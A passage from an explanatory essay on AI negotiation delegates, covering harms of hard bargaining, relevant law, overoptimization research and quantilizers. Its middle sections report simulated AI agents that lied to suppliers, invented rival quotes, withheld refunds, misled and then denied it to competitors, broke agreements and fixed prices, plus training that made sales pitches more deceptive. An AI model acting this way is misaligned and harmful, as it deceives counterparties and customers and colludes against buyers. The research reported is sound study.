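In the MIT competition, the other side rated each negotiation right after it ended. Such a rating matters more to the principal if it predicts how people behave later. The best evidence on this comes from a study of job offers, in which Curhan, Elfenbein and Kilduff (2009) asked people about the negotiation over their offer. A year later, those with a better impression of the negotiation were more satisfied with their pay and their job, and less inclined to leave. The economic value of the negotiated terms had no apparent effect on any of these.

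That result fits the view that harsh negotiation does harm after the deal is signed, but it is a correlation. A cheerful person may rate both the negotiation and the job highly, and a good employer may both negotiate kindly and be pleasant to work for. The result may also apply less to suppliers, because an employee works with the other side every day, while a seal supplier may hear from its customer four times a year. A sales manager's hurt feelings also matter less when someone else decides what to ship.

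There is even less evidence about AI delegates. Vaccaro and colleagues modelled their MIT competition on the tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, in which computer programs repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with or exploit each other. Axelrod found that cooperation becomes more attractive when the players are likely to meet again. The MIT competition couldn't test this because its encounters were one-off. The experiments by Anthropic, Zhu and colleagues, and Liang and Xu didn't follow a buyer and a supplier through a series of orders either. The claim that delegates damage relationships therefore rests on the theory and on human cases.

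### Relationships that cost too much, or never existed

Many suppliers have no personal relationship with their customer that a chatbot could damage. This was probably true of the suppliers that signed Walmart's standard terms without negotiating. Suppliers that previously had to accept standard terms may welcome the chance to ask for something.

To have a reason to be honest, a supplier needs only a margin and a good chance of further orders, not a friendship with the buyer. A small supplier that has never spoken to anyone at the buyer may still choose good materials because it wants to keep the account. If a chatbot takes most of its margin, it has less reason to do so, just as an old partner would. Suppliers of standard products, whose quality the buyer can check on delivery, have the least to lose.

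Long relationships can also hide waste. In Macaulay's account, salesmen took purchasing agents to dinner and gave them Christmas gifts, hoping to make a sale. A buyer's engineers sometimes repaid a helpful supplier by writing specifications that only that supplier could meet. The buyer's owners paid for this favor through higher prices, and they may never have known. An AI delegate that doesn't accept dinners or gifts and asks several firms for quotes could save them a good deal of money.

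In the pump seal example, a seller needs a margin of only 0.89 to stay honest when δ = 0.9. If the old margin was 4, perhaps because the buyer and the seller had known each other for years, a delegate could cut the price from 22 to 19 without any loss of quality, saving the firm 3 per seal. Cutting another 0.50 would reduce the margin to less than the seller needs to stay honest, and would cost the firm 15.50. Neither the principal nor the delegate can tell from rising savings that the next cut will go too far. They also can't calculate the exact limit, because they don't know the seller's costs or how much it values the next order.

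AI delegates can keep complete records, which could give them an advantage in keeping unwritten promises. When a purchasing manager leaves, her successor may not know that the supplier accepted a cancelled order in March and expects a favor in return. A delegate could record every favor on both sides. It could also compare repair logs with delivery dates and notice early that a batch of seals was worse than usual. In the example, with a margin of 1, reducing the time to discovery from four orders to one lowers the δ that the seller needs from 0.97 to 0.89. The buyer could then get seals of the promised quality from sellers who are less sure of its future business.

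Whether a delegate uses its records to return favors depends on how it is scored. If its score counts the principal's later purchases and the quality of the seals, it has good reason to return the favor from March. If it is scored on today's price, it could use the same records to work out the lowest price each supplier has ever accepted without leaving. A supplier held to that price has almost no margin left, so it has almost nothing to lose by shipping grade 0.

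## Who else bears the cost when many AI agents bargain hard?

A supplier that responds to a price squeeze by shipping worse seals passes the loss back to the buyer. If it instead cuts its workers' pay or stops treating its waste, the seals stay as good as before and the loss falls on people who had no part in the deal.

Complaints about hard bargaining often fail to distinguish between a transfer from one side to the other, a loss to both sides, and a loss to outsiders. The pump seal example can illustrate all three. For the last row of the table, suppose that the seller's cost of 18 for a grade 2 seal includes 1 for treating waste water, and that the treatment prevents a harm of 3 to the plant's neighbours.

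| What the delegate achieves | Buyer | Seller | Neighbours | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The price of a grade 2 seal falls from 27 to 19 | +8 | −8 | 0 | 0 |
| The price falls from 22 to 11, and the grade from 2 to 0 | −5 | −3 | 0 | −8 |
| The price of a grade 2 seal falls from 19 to 18 because the seller stops treating its waste | +1 | 0 | −3 | −2 |

A savings report would show a lower price in every row. The largest saving, 50%, is in the row where buyer and seller both lose.

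A pure transfer leaves the total unchanged, but people may still care who gets the money. The 8 per seal might have been the profit of a seller with no competitors, or most of the income of a small workshop.

A delegate that counted everything the buyer values would have avoided the loss of durability, because it would never have bought grade 0 seals at 11. It would still accept the untreated seal at 18, and the waste water that comes with it, because the buyer saves 1 and loses nothing it cares about. Clean water for the neighbours is an unmeasured term only if the buyer values it, so a delegate can serve its principal perfectly and still leave society worse off.

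Scoring the delegate on both sides' gains doesn't help either. Gillespie and Bazerman (1997), in *Parasitic Integration*, describe agreements that seem to benefit everyone in the negotiation because part of the gain comes from someone outside it. Without waste treatment, the buyer and seller's joint gain is 19 per seal instead of 18, so a measure of joint value like the one in the MIT competition would rate that deal higher.

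### Workers, neighbours and smaller buyers

Suppliers can save money by cutting wages. In 2017 the International Labour Organization published *Purchasing Practices and Working Conditions in Global Supply Chains*, a survey of 1,454 suppliers in 87 countries, 39% of whom said they had accepted orders priced below their production costs. A supplier may do this to keep its factory busy or in the hope of better orders later, but it has to make up the difference somewhere. The 39% figure is based on what suppliers reported about their customers, and it doesn't show how much of the shortfall came out of pay.

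Wilmers (2018), in *Wage Stagnation and Buyer Power*, used several decades of data on listed American companies and found that those that came to depend more on large buyers paid their workers less. He attributes about 10% of the wage stagnation in nonfinancial firms since the 1970s to this dependence. The data are observational, so a supplier's other troubles may explain part of the link. Wilmers also studied dependence on large buyers rather than how hard they bargained over any one contract.

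If the seal maker cuts wages by 1 per seal and the price falls by 1, the workers lose what the buyer gains, and the total is unchanged. Cutting safety can reduce the total, as with the waste water. If a machine guard costs 1 per seal and prevents injuries that would cost the workers 3, removing it hurts the workers more than it helps the buyer.

Smaller buyers may also pay more when a large one wins a discount, which economists call the *waterbed effect*. *Buyer Power and the "Waterbed Effect"* (Inderst and Valletti, 2011) explains this through competition between the buyers. The large buyer uses its discount to cut its own prices and takes customers from a smaller rival. The rival then buys less, so it gains less from changing suppliers, and the supplier can charge it more. The popular explanation, that the supplier has to recover its lost profit from someone, is incomplete, because a supplier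 that could profitably charge small buyers more would probably have done so already.

Suppose another supplier offers the same seal at 19 each, but switching to it costs a buyer 100 in testing and paperwork. A firm that buys 100 seals will pay up to 20 each before it switches. If it loses half its customers to a larger rival and needs only 50 seals, it will pay up to 21 each. The mechanism is sound, but it requires particular conditions. The UK Competition Commission considered the effect in its grocery retailing inquiry, which ended in 2008, and was not convinced that it was happening.

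None of this research involved AI delegates. It describes what can happen after a supplier agrees to a low price, and the supplier's wage bill doesn't depend on whether a person or a program negotiated that price. An AI delegate could also mistreat its counterparty during the negotiation by lying or making threats, and there is now some evidence on that.

### Lies to suppliers in a simulated business

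Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems by having them run businesses, built a simulation called Vending-Bench. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a model in the current version runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year. The model orders stock, sets prices, deals with disruptions and negotiates with suppliers, some of them adversarial. It starts with $500, and its prompt tells it to do whatever it takes to maximize its bank balance at the end of the year. The headline score is an average over five runs. In a multiplayer version, the Arena, several models run competing machines at the same location.

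Several of Anthropic's Claude models lied to suppliers to get lower prices. Claude World, a website that summarised Andon Labs' findings, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 told one supplier it bought exclusively from them while also ordering from competitors, and obtained a 40% discount. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a later model falsely told a supplier that it had "a competing distributor quoting lower". TechFeed, a Japanese news site, reports that Claude Opus 5 made similar false claims when tested in July 2026.

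Customers lost money too. Inc. reports that Opus 4.6 offered a customer a $3.50 refund and then decided against it. According to Claude World, the model listed avoiding refunds among its successful strategies in its review of the year and estimated that this had saved hundreds of dollars. Opus 5 did not falsely promise refunds, but it ignored complaints that should have led to them. The objective rewards this behavior because a refund reduces the bank balance by its full amount, while the customer's trust counts only if it brings in later sales.

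The agents also targeted their competitors. Futurism reports that Opus 4.6 sent competitors to expensive suppliers, later denied it, and sold them chocolate bars at a steep markup when they badly needed stock. According to TechFeed, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements with its rivals in the Arena, compared with two for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, an open model. Opus 5 dropped its agreement with Kimi K3 and did not disclose this for a week, while both rivals were undercutting Opus 5.

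These results show that capable models can produce such tactics without being explicitly told to deceive. They are weaker evidence of how large the problem is in real purchasing. Most of the published comparisons test different models under the same prompt, so they don't isolate the effect of telling a model to maximize its balance. A useful comparison would give the same model a prompt that also asked it to deal honestly. The agents were also under extreme pressure. *Andon Labs*, a page of third-party notes on Anthropic's testing of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the Arena prompt threatened underperforming agents with shutdown.

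The models also often recognised that they were in a simulation. Fable 5 once reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were simulated. A model that does this in a simulation might still be scrupulous in a real business, just as a person who bluffs at poker may be scrupulous at work. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs replies that nobody has shown that AI models separate tests from real operations as reliably as people separate video games from life, according to TechFeed. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* cautions that the result doesn't prove Opus 5 would behave this way in a live business.

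The results are mixed on whether dishonesty raised earnings. In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the model still fixed prices, but Andon Labs found none of the other deception it had seen in earlier models. Opus 4.8 earned much less than they did, and Opus 4.7 got suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. But Opus 4.8 also left its machine mostly empty, overpriced its drinks and wired money to fraudulent wholesalers, any of which would have cut its earnings. Fable 5 lied and colluded but earned less than Opus 4.7, and in the Arena it finished behind GPT-5.5, which never accepted an offer to collude. Opus 5 invented supplier bids and set a record, with an average final balance of $11,182, according to TechRepublic.

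### Training on what customers choose

Vending-Bench puts pressure on a model through its prompt, while El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, applied it through training. They had two small open models, Llama and Qwen, write sales pitches for electronics from Amazon's product descriptions. Twenty simulated customers each read two pitches for the same product and chose one, and El and Zou trained the model on the pitch that the majority preferred. A second training method also taught the model to predict the customers' comments. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful, but only the customers' votes determined which pitches the models learned from.

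In one example, the untrained model's pitch for a watch case didn't mention its material. After the simpler kind of training, the pitch mentioned "high-quality materials". After the training that included comments, the pitch described the case as silicone, a detail that wasn't in the product description.

The abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both numbers are for Llama, but they come from different training methods. The sales figure measures wins in head-to-head contests, not the number of sales. The trained model's pitch won about 56.3% of contests against the untrained model's, instead of 50%.

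| Model and training | Contests won against the untrained model | Misleading pitches before | Misleading pitches after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, votes only | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, votes and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, votes only | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, votes and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |

Qwen became more misleading while gaining almost no sales, so its deception wasn't a side effect of selling more. For Llama, the method that won slightly more contests increased deception less. The changes are also small. If each model wrote one pitch for each of the 1,024 test products, Llama's misleading pitches rose from about 23 to at most 27, and Qwen's from about 9 to 15. Chance could produce differences of that size. El and Zou got consistent results when they ran the AI judge three times to flag misleading pitches, but we can't learn from repeated runs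 on the same pitches how much a new set would differ.

The evidence for a real effect is stronger when the sales results are considered together with El and Zou's parallel experiments on election messages and social media posts. When results are averaged over the two training methods, harmful content rose in nine of ten comparisons. The largest rise was in false claims in Qwen's social media posts, from 1.66% to as much as 4.79%. In the tenth comparison, Llama's social media posts became more accurate.

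Human readers preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, so the gain in persuasiveness carried over to real people. The test didn't measure whether the misleading claims caused that preference. The experiment also involved no bargaining, and a supplier negotiating with an AI delegate can ask for proof. But the training rewarded the models for getting a yes without checking how they got it, which is the kind of training that would worry a counterparty most.

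### Sellers that stop competing

When sellers collude, buyers pay more. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which three to eight AI agents with the same wholesale cost competed as sellers, each told to maximize its own profit. In this setting, known as *Bertrand competition*, buyers go to the cheapest seller, so rivals should undercut one another until the price is close to the wholesale cost. Agents with a private channel began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

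Andon Labs also found collusion. Opus 4.8 raised the price of its main drinks by about 34% after agreeing on the price with competitors. In further simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, two equally collusive models would show a gap that large by chance about one time in ten, so the results are better evidence that models can collude than that Fable 5 does it more.

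Buying agents could do the same in reverse by all making the same low offer. A supplier could then no longer reject a harsh buyer for a more generous one. If every buyer's delegate held the seal maker's margin below what the maker needs to stay honest, nobody could count on getting a grade 2 seal, and buyers and sellers would all lose. Anthropic's experiment tested only sellers, so this is only a possibility.

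### What scale adds

AI delegates make it worthwhile to bargain over contracts that used to be too small. Suppose a negotiation takes $500 of a human buyer's time and saves 3%, the figure Walmart reported in 2023. Negotiating any contract worth less than about $16,700 would then lose money. If software cuts the cost to $5, the threshold drops to about $170. The suppliers below the old threshold are mostly small, and the buyer's lack of time may have protected their margins more than their skill did. At Walmart, the change could affect the roughly 20,000 suppliers that had signed standard terms.

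Rare faults also add up across many pitches. The increase in Llama's misleading pitches was at most 0.32 percentage points, or about three per thousand. A shop that writes a thousand pitches a year would hardly notice, but a system that writes a million would produce up to 3,200 more misleading ones.

A shared model changes the pattern of harm even when it doesn't change the average. Suppose 1,000 firms each have their own human buyer, and one buyer in a hundred invents rival quotes. About ten firms will be dishonest, and a supplier who catches one of them can sell to another firm. If all the firms instead use the same model, and there is a 1% chance that it has this habit, the expected number of dishonest firms is still ten. But either none of the firms will be dishonest or all of them will, leaving suppliers with no honest buyer.

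Anthropic's experiments suggest that copies of one model behave very alike. In a software project, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for a piece of work. In a repeated game where players could cooperate or exploit one another, the agents settled on the same strategy and began exploiting one another at the same moment, which reduced everyone's reward. Anthropic expects more variety in real markets, because agents there will have different instructions and histories and run on different companies' models. Two firms with different prompts may therefore get different behavior from the same model, though a tendency acquired in training could persist under both prompts.

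A shared fault is also easier to repair. Retraining 1,000 buyers who invent quotes would take years, but a developer can correct one model and update every firm at once. The developer first has to learn about the fault, though, and the firms that profit from it have little reason to report it. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, model a related problem with agents that operate people's online accounts. In their model, the agent's provider invests less in safety than would be best for society, because some of the risk falls on counterparties and other users.

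### Lower prices and better-armed suppliers

The firm's customers may share what it saves by bargaining hard, and how much they get depends on competition. A firm with many close rivals must pass on most of a cost saving, while a monopolist whose sales fall by the same amount for each dollar added to the price will pass on half. If such a monopolist saves 8 per seal, its customers get 4. A lower price can also undo an earlier harm, for example if the seller's old margin of 9 came from a cartel. These benefits are a good defense of bargaining that only transfers money from seller to buyer, but a poor defense of dropping the waste treatment, because the neighbours lose 3 even if customers receive the whole saving of 1.

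Weak parties can use AI delegates too. A small supplier that could never afford a professional negotiator may now get an AI one for a few dollars. Cheaper searches for new suppliers would also weaken the waterbed effect on small buyers. If software cut the cost of switching from 100 to 20 in the earlier example, the firm that needs only 50 seals would pay at most 19.40 per seal instead of 21.

But better models may go first to those who can pay for them. Zhu and colleagues warn that unequal access could reinforce economic disparities, since one side's gain in their simulated sales was always the other's loss. The price gaps in Project Deal also suggest this risk.

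A weaker delegate may also be easier to deceive. Anthropic had models make decisions based on reports from four sources, one of which lied at a set rate. The models weren't told that any source might be unreliable. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to about 62%, while the more capable Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. But a newer model isn't always a safer representative. In Vending-Bench, Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as the older Opus 4.7, and in one run it paid more than $9,000 toward a worthless "membership".

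Bargaining skill also can't make up for a lack of alternatives. A workshop that sells 60% of its output to one customer has to accept almost any price that keeps it open, however well its delegate argues. The delegate helps more if it finds a second customer.

### What the law already forbids

Many of the tactics in these simulations would be illegal, or at least grounds for a lawsuit, in a real market. In many legal systems, a party that agreed to a contract because of a false statement of an important fact can cancel it or claim damages. An invented rival offer can count as such a statement. In *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm Building Corp.* (1952), the highest court of Massachusetts held that a tenant could sue a landlord who got a higher rent by falsely claiming that someone else had offered to pay it. El and Zou add that inventing a product feature, like the silicone watch case, could violate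 Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans deceptive practices in American commerce.

A firm is unlikely to escape liability by blaming its software. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom the airline's website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, but the ruling reflects the ordinary principle that a business is generally responsible for what it tells its customers.

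Buyers pay a higher price whether or not the collusion is illegal, and competition law covers only some of it. Agreements between competitors to fix prices are illegal in both the United States and the European Union, and that would include the price floors Anthropic's agents agreed on in private. But matching a rival's public price without an agreement is generally legal, so the agents that colluded by watching the list might have broken no law.

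Some laws protect smaller buyers and suppliers directly. In the United States, the Robinson–Patman Act of 1936 restricts sellers from charging competing buyers different prices when this harms competition, and it also applies to a buyer that knowingly obtains such a price. It makes exceptions, such as for discounts that reflect the lower cost of serving a large customer. But the Federal Trade Commission brought no cases under the act for more than twenty years before it sued a drinks distributor in December 2024.

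The European Union has stricter rules for food. Directive 2019/633, on unfair trading practices in the agricultural and food supply chain, protects suppliers with a turnover of up to €350 million when they sell to buyers in a higher size band. For example, it covers a lettuce grower with sales of €1.5 million that supplies a supermarket chain. The chain must not:

- pay later than 30 days for perishable goods, or 60 days for others
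- cancel an order for perishable goods at less than 30 days' notice
- change the terms of supply on its own
- threaten to retaliate against a supplier who uses its legal rights

These bans apply even if the supplier agreed to the practice, which matters for a delegate that offers a higher price in exchange for more time to pay. Offering the lettuce grower a few cents more for 75 days' credit would still be illegal. The directive allows some other practices, such as charging the supplier for advertising, only if both sides agreed to them clearly in advance.

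The directive doesn't set a minimum price, so a buyer can comply and still pay less than a crop cost to grow. Spain goes further and requires the price to cover the producer's costs. The directive also doesn't help the maker of pump seals, who is outside the food supply chain.

These rules can be enforced only if someone notices a breach. A supplier who is told of a lower quote usually can't check whether it exists. A firm that keeps its delegate's messages creates better evidence than a phone call would leave, but the supplier may have to sue to see the messages it wasn't sent.

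The plant's neighbours have to rely on environmental law, which generally punishes the polluter, not its customer. Suppose the law requires waste treatment, skipping it saves the seller 1 per seal, and inspectors catch one violation in ten. The fine then has to exceed 10 per seal to make skipping treatment unprofitable. If the law doesn't require treatment, the seller can skip it openly, and a delegate that asks a thousand suppliers what they could leave out is likely to find one that offers to.

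## When does reducing the pressure on price help?

A delegate asks suppliers what they could leave out because its objective rewards every further cut in price. Holmström and Milgrom proposed weakening the teacher's reward for test scores, and a principal can likewise make a delegate push less hard on price. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the idea to AI with the example of a self-driving car. Its designers can easily reward speed but have only unreliable ways to reward cooperation with other drivers. They may have to reward speed less than they could, so that it doesn't outweigh the weaker signal for cooperation. Sometimes they should leave an easily measured outcome out of the reward altogether.

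A principal or developer can mute the pressure on price in several ways:

- give price a smaller weight relative to whatever else is in the objective
- set a target price and have the delegate stop bargaining once it gets there
- limit the number of rounds
- stop training early, or penalize the model during training for drifting from its original behavior
- have the delegate pick at random among the cheaper deals an ordinary buyer might make, instead of hunting for the cheapest deal possible

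All of them rely on something else to look after quality once the pressure on price falls.

### Pump seals at lower pressure

Suppose the seal buyer's delegate gives price a weight of *a* and counts only a share *d* of durability's true value of 8 per grade. The share *d* measures the delegate's own care for quality, which might come from the human writing the model learned from or from a weak reward in training. The delegate then maximizes 8*dq* − *ap*, where *p* is the price, and agrees to grade 2*d*/*a*. Halving *a*, the pressure on price, therefore doubles the grade, as doubling *d* would.

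Lower pressure also has a cost, because a delegate that cares less about price will haggle less over the seller's margin. Let that margin be 1/*a*, so that it is 1 at full pressure (*a* = 1), as before. The price is 10 + 2*q*² + 1/*a*, and

buyer's net gain = 10 + 8*q* − 2*q*² − 1/*a*

| Pressure, *a* | Grade if *d* = 0.5 | Price | Buyer's net gain | Grade if *d* = 0 | Price | Buyer's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
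| 1 | 1 | 13 | 15 | 0 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.75 | 1.33 | 14.89 | 15.78 | 0 | 11.33 | 8.67 |
| 0.57 | 1.75 | 17.88 | 16.13 | 0 | 11.75 | 8.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 20 | 16 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 46 | 6 | 0 | 14 | 6 |

With *d* = 0.5, the buyer does best at a pressure of about 0.57, which recovers a little more than half of the 2 it was losing at full pressure. Reducing the pressure to 0.5 would bring the ideal grade, but the extra durability is worth less than the extra margin the buyer would pay for it. At 0.25 the delegate overshoots the ideal grade and pays 46 for a grade 4 seal, which leaves the buyer worse off than it would be with a delegate that ignored durability and pushed as hard as it could on price.

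When *d* = 0, reducing the pressure on price only raises the price. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model has a similar condition: weakening the incentive for measured work helps only if the agent has some other reason to do the unmeasured work.

In this example, muting helps if *d* is between about 0.07 and 0.93. Below that range, the gain in durability is too small to make up for the larger margin. Above it, the grade is already so close to ideal that muting can improve it very little.

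A firm usually won't know *d*. If *d* is equally likely to be 0 or 0.5, the best pressure is 0.67, and muting adds only 0.25 to the average net gain, compared with 1.13 for a firm that knows *d* is 0.5. The firm could find out which value is right by buying one batch at full pressure and another at 0.75, then testing the seals. The second batch will cost 1.89 more per seal and last noticeably longer if *d* is 0.5, but will cost 0.33 more and last no longer if *d* is 0.

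The overshoot at 0.25 assumes that the delegate cares about durability for its own sake but about price only as much as its objective rewards a low one. In the model of Wang and Huang, the delegate partly shares all of the principal's goals, including saving money. If it is half driven by its evaluation, and the evaluation rewards a low price at its true value, then *a* is 1 and *d* is 0.5. Removing the reward for price entirely lowers *a* only to 0.5, so the delegate agrees to grade 2 and can't overshoot. Heavy muting is therefore most dangerous with a delegate that likes good products and cares little about the budget.

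### A target price or fewer rounds

Suppose the firm sets a target price of 19 and the delegate gains nothing from going below it. All offers at or below 19 are equally good on price, so the delegate chooses between them on durability, even if it cares about durability only slightly. It seeks the best seal it can get for 19, which is grade 2 with a margin of 1, and the buyer nets 17. A smaller weight on price works well only if *d* is fairly large, but a target can work with any *d* above zero. The home contractor on a fixed wage was in a similar position.

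The target doesn't have to be exact. With a target of 15, the buyer gets a seal of about grade 1.4 and a net gain of 16.3. With a target of 25, the buyer gets about grade 2.6 and a net gain of 16.2. But if the delegate gives no weight to durability, the seller can supply grade 0 at a price of 19. The buyer then nets 1, compared with 9 if the delegate had pushed the price down to 11.

A hard-to-reach target doesn't relieve much pressure. A reader commenting on *when to use quantilization*, an online forum essay, makes a similar point about grading teachers pass or fail. Good teachers who expect to pass can stop drilling for the test if they care about real learning, but weak teachers will still drill. Similarly, a delegate with a target price of 12 has to give up most of the durability, because no seal above about grade 0.7 is available at that price.

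The effect of limiting the number of rounds depends on what the seller concedes first. Suppose the seller first asks 27 for a grade 2 seal, with a margin of 9, and the delegate gets 2 off the price in each round.

| Rounds | Price | Buyer's net gain if the seller cuts its margin first | Buyer's net gain if the seller cuts the grade first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 23 | 13 | 8.3 |
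| 4 | 19 | 17 | 1 |
| 6 | 15 | 16.3 | 5 |
| 8 | 11 | 9 | 9 |

A limit of four rounds is ideal if the seller cuts its margin first, but it is the worst possible limit if the seller cuts the grade first, because after four rounds the delegate has given up all the durability without reducing the margin. The seller would rather cut the grade, since that lowers its costs as much as its price, whereas cutting the margin reduces its profit. A limit on rounds is therefore risky unless something else prevents the seller from cutting the grade.

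### When training pushes too hard

In the margin-first column, the buyer's net gain rises and then falls while the price keeps improving. Researchers have found the same pattern, called *overoptimization*, in the training of language models. Developers often train these models to raise a score that is a proxy for what people want. The score comes from a *reward model*, a second AI system that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which they would prefer.

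Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of optimizing harder against this proxy. Collecting enough human judgments would have been expensive, so they used one large reward model in place of people and called its score the "gold" score. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and then optimized a language model against those. As optimization continued, the gold score rose and then fell.

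They measured the amount of optimization by *KL divergence*, which is how far the model's probabilities for its answers have moved from where they started. Let *D* be the square root of that divergence. If the model writes *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the change in the gold score is close to

*D*(*g* − *hD*)

where *g* and *h* are constants that depend on the reward model. The gold score peaks at *D* = *g*/2*h* and is back where it started at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, in which the model's behavior changes step by step in response to its rewards, the formula that fits is *D*(*g* − *h* log *D*). The decline is slower, and the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data on up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

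Larger reward models and more training data reduced the damage. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. A larger language model didn't overoptimize more than a smaller one, although one might expect a more capable system to exploit the proxy faster.

Gao and colleagues also tested a penalty on KL divergence, meant to keep a model close to its original behavior. At a given distance from the original model, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score. In effect, it only stopped the training earlier, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. A developer therefore still has to decide when to stop, and the proxy score can't be used to decide this because it keeps improving after the gold score peaks. Someone has to check performance on the real goal from time to time, for example by testing some of the seals.

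Noise in the proxy is not enough to explain the decline. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy equals the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a higher proxy score still improves the true value, though by less than the score suggests. An AI delegate also bears no wage risk, so the case for reducing the pressure on price has to rest on a conflict between the measured and unmeasured terms.

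Later work has found overoptimization in other kinds of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that learn directly from people's choices, without a separate reward model, and found that the reinforcement-learning formula fitted them too. Models trained this way often learn that longer answers are preferred. Correcting for length did not stop the overoptimization and may have made it worse. Similarly, if a firm notices its delegate giving up warranties and adds a correction for them, the delegate may start giving up some other term instead.

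Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data to the formula. They used a much larger gold model, with 70 billion parameters, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. Their law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. It suggests that how far a developer can safely optimize against a proxy depends on how much data about people's preferences the proxy was trained on.

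These experiments scored answers to written instructions, not negotiations, and AI models supplied the gold scores. They are good evidence that moderate optimization can work better than either none or too much, but they don't show how hard a firm's delegate should bargain.

Marklund and colleagues prove a theoretical counterpart, which they call "Goldilocks' Law". However little designers can convey about what they want, some proxy within that limit, optimized with some level of pressure, does better on average than acting with no information. The theorem requires that some of the best uninformed strategies turn out better than others. It doesn't show how to find the right level of pressure, or that every proxy has one. For example, a price-only objective for the seal buyer has no such level if *d* is zero and the margin is already at its minimum.

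### Choosing among ordinary deals

A *quantilizer* can protect quality even if the delegate doesn't value it. Jessica Taylor, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the idea in a 2016 workshop paper. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer starts with a range of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by its objective and picks at random from the top fraction *f*.

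With *f* = 0.1, each action in the top tenth becomes ten times as likely as before, and the rest are never chosen. An action that people take once in a thousand cases can happen at most once in a hundred. If the objective misses some harm, the expected harm is at most 1/*f* times its ordinary level, here ten times. Taylor proved that no other method gets a higher score under the same limit.

Suppose that 5% of a firm's past purchases were grade 0 seals priced at 11, and the other 95% were grade 2 seals at prices spread evenly between 19 and 27. A delegate sees only the price, and it now imitates a random purchase from the cheapest fraction *f* of these purchases.

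| Fraction, *f* | Share of grade 0 seals | Average price | Buyer's average net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copies past buying) | 5% | 22.40 | 12.8 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 19.91 | 14.5 |
| 0.3 | 17% | 18.54 | 14.8 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 15.11 | 12.9 |
| 0.05 or less | 100% | 11 | 9 |

At *f* = 0.3 the buyer gains 2 more than it did from its past purchases, because the delegate mostly avoids sellers with large margins. At *f* = 0.05 the buyer does no better than it would with a price minimizer. The delegate doesn't consider durability in any of these rows. Most of the deals it can copy are good because the firm's earlier buyers did consider durability.

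The method also inherits those buyers' faults. If they overpaid an old friend for years, a cautious quantilizer will mostly go on overpaying. MIRI also reports that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. If a delegate picks from the top tenth separately for each of three successive offers, an unusual sequence of offers can become up to 1,000 times as likely. The delegate would do better to choose one strategy for the whole negotiation, which limits the increase to ten times.

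Suppliers could also flood the delegate with cheap quotes for poor seals if it picks from the cheapest tenth of the quotes it receives, rather than from past purchases. A reply to the reader's comment about teachers raises this problem. The guarantee assumes a fixed amount of false performance among the candidates, but that amount may have no limit once the candidates try to exploit the measure.

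According to *when to use quantilization*, the method is best where hidden effects can be far worse than expected but not far better. If possible losses are limited but possible hidden gains aren't, full optimization or plain imitation offers a better guarantee. A poor seal leaves the buyer at most 16 worse off than a grade 2 seal, so a guarantee against extreme losses would matter more for a part whose failure could injure someone.

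### How far a correlated proxy can be trusted

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) also give past behavior a central role in *Correlated Proxies*. They define a reasonable proxy as one that correlates with the true goal under some *base policy*, meaning an existing way of behaving. For example, average traffic speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as people drive normally. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy serves the true goal worse than the base policy did.

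For the firm that had always bought grade 2 seals, a low price correlated perfectly with a high net gain. A price-only delegate that buys grade 0 at 11 is hacking that proxy if the firm used to net 13 on average, but not if it used to net 8, because then the purchase leaves the firm better off than before.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a penalty for moving away from the base policy can guarantee an improvement in the true goal, and that the penalty can be smaller when the correlation is stronger. They measure the distance by the *χ² divergence*, which is the squared proportional change in how often each thing happens, averaged over what the base policy does. A quantilizer that picks from the best fraction *f* has a χ² divergence of 1/*f* − 1, which is 1 for the best half and 9 for the best tenth.

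A short calculation shows why correlation matters. Let ρ be the correlation under the base policy, and measure gains in standard deviations. Part of the proxy moves with the true goal, and the rest is unrelated to it. At a given χ², the unrelated part can't account for more than √((1 − ρ²)χ²) of the measured gain. The remainder must come from the true goal, so

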